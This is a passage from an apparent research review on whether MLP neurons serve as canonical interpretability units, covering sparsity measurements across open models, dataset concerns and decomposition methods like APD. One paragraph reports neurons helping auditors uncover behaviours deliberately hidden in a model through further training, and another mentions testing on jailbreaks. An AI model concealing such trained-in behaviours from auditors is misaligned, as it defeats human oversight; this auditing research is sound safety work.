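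The test covers only what a neuron contributes at once, so a neuron that contributes one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative would pass. The "John" neuron is monosemantic in its output but ambiguous in what it detects, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the model is representing hacking or scripture.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model by further training. These results show that neurons are a useful tool that takes few resources. They are weaker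 evidence that neurons are the right units, since a method such as keyword search can be useful without identifying a model's units.

### The replies

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, although the number needed kept rising with model size. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

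| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The post also questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. The 92.2% covers only neurons in the experts that the router picks, and excludes an always-on expert that Goodfire left intact. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

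Some of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

I think the rising counts are a serious problem for explaining everything a model does on a token, because no one can read 286,000 descriptions. They matter less for explaining one behaviour, which may involve only a few of those neurons, as in the circuit for subject–verb agreement.

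In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability in order to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters a great deal which prompts the Goodfire results came from. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, the system prompts that tell a model how to behave, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it is more informative about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt.

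Goodfire's 2.9% is also an average over many tokens, so large failures on rare inputs can barely change it. The loss-recovered score for SAEs has the same problem. One neuron in the study has a main role related to Colorado and a rare one related to tornadoes. An auditor might care most about such rare roles.

### Whether a readable neuron is a basic unit

Neurons do well on uniqueness, one of the three conditions for canonical units. A given network has only one set of neurons, and nobody has to choose a dictionary size or a random seed to find them. The case for neurons is weaker across networks. When Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models, neurons matched less well between the models than SAE latents did. Cammarata's coarse and fine car neurons also look a lot like feature splitting, except that the level of detail depends on the size of the network instead of the size of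 the SAE. This is an improvement for understanding what one particular network does, but it doesn't give us a list of features that all networks share.

Completeness is harder to achieve with neurons. They exist only in the MLP layers, so a list of them leaves out how attention heads determine where information moves, which VPD is meant to decompose. Ignoring the weak activations also leaves something out, since removing them raised the loss.

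It is an open question whether neurons can be split into smaller meaningful units. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split individual neurons without running the model on any text. They noticed that when a neuron encodes a single coherent concept, its weights favour a few words of the vocabulary far more than the rest, so they rotate a neuron's weights to find directions with this property. These directions are also a stronger baseline for judging neurons than the random directions that Tigges and colleagues used. To show that neurons are special, we should show that they beat the best alternative directions in the layer, not just random ones.

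The toy model with 50 neurons and 100 functions is the clearest case where neurons are not atomic. A description of what each neuron does would be accurate, but Braun and colleagues say that it "fails to carve the network at its joints", because each function uses several neurons and each neuron serves several functions. When they removed a random half of APD's components, the output barely changed unless that half included components for the active inputs, in which case the error was large. The components can therefore be removed separately, unlike the neurons.

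Cammarata could reply that researchers built this toy model to have too few neurons, and that trained language models mostly don't work like that. The 2026 evidence gives this reply some support. But the two proposals still disagree about the toy model, even though both take their units from the network itself and account for all of its behaviour. Its input weights can be divided into 50 neurons or 100 components, and the choice depends on whether we want parts that the architecture defines or parts that we can remove one at a time.
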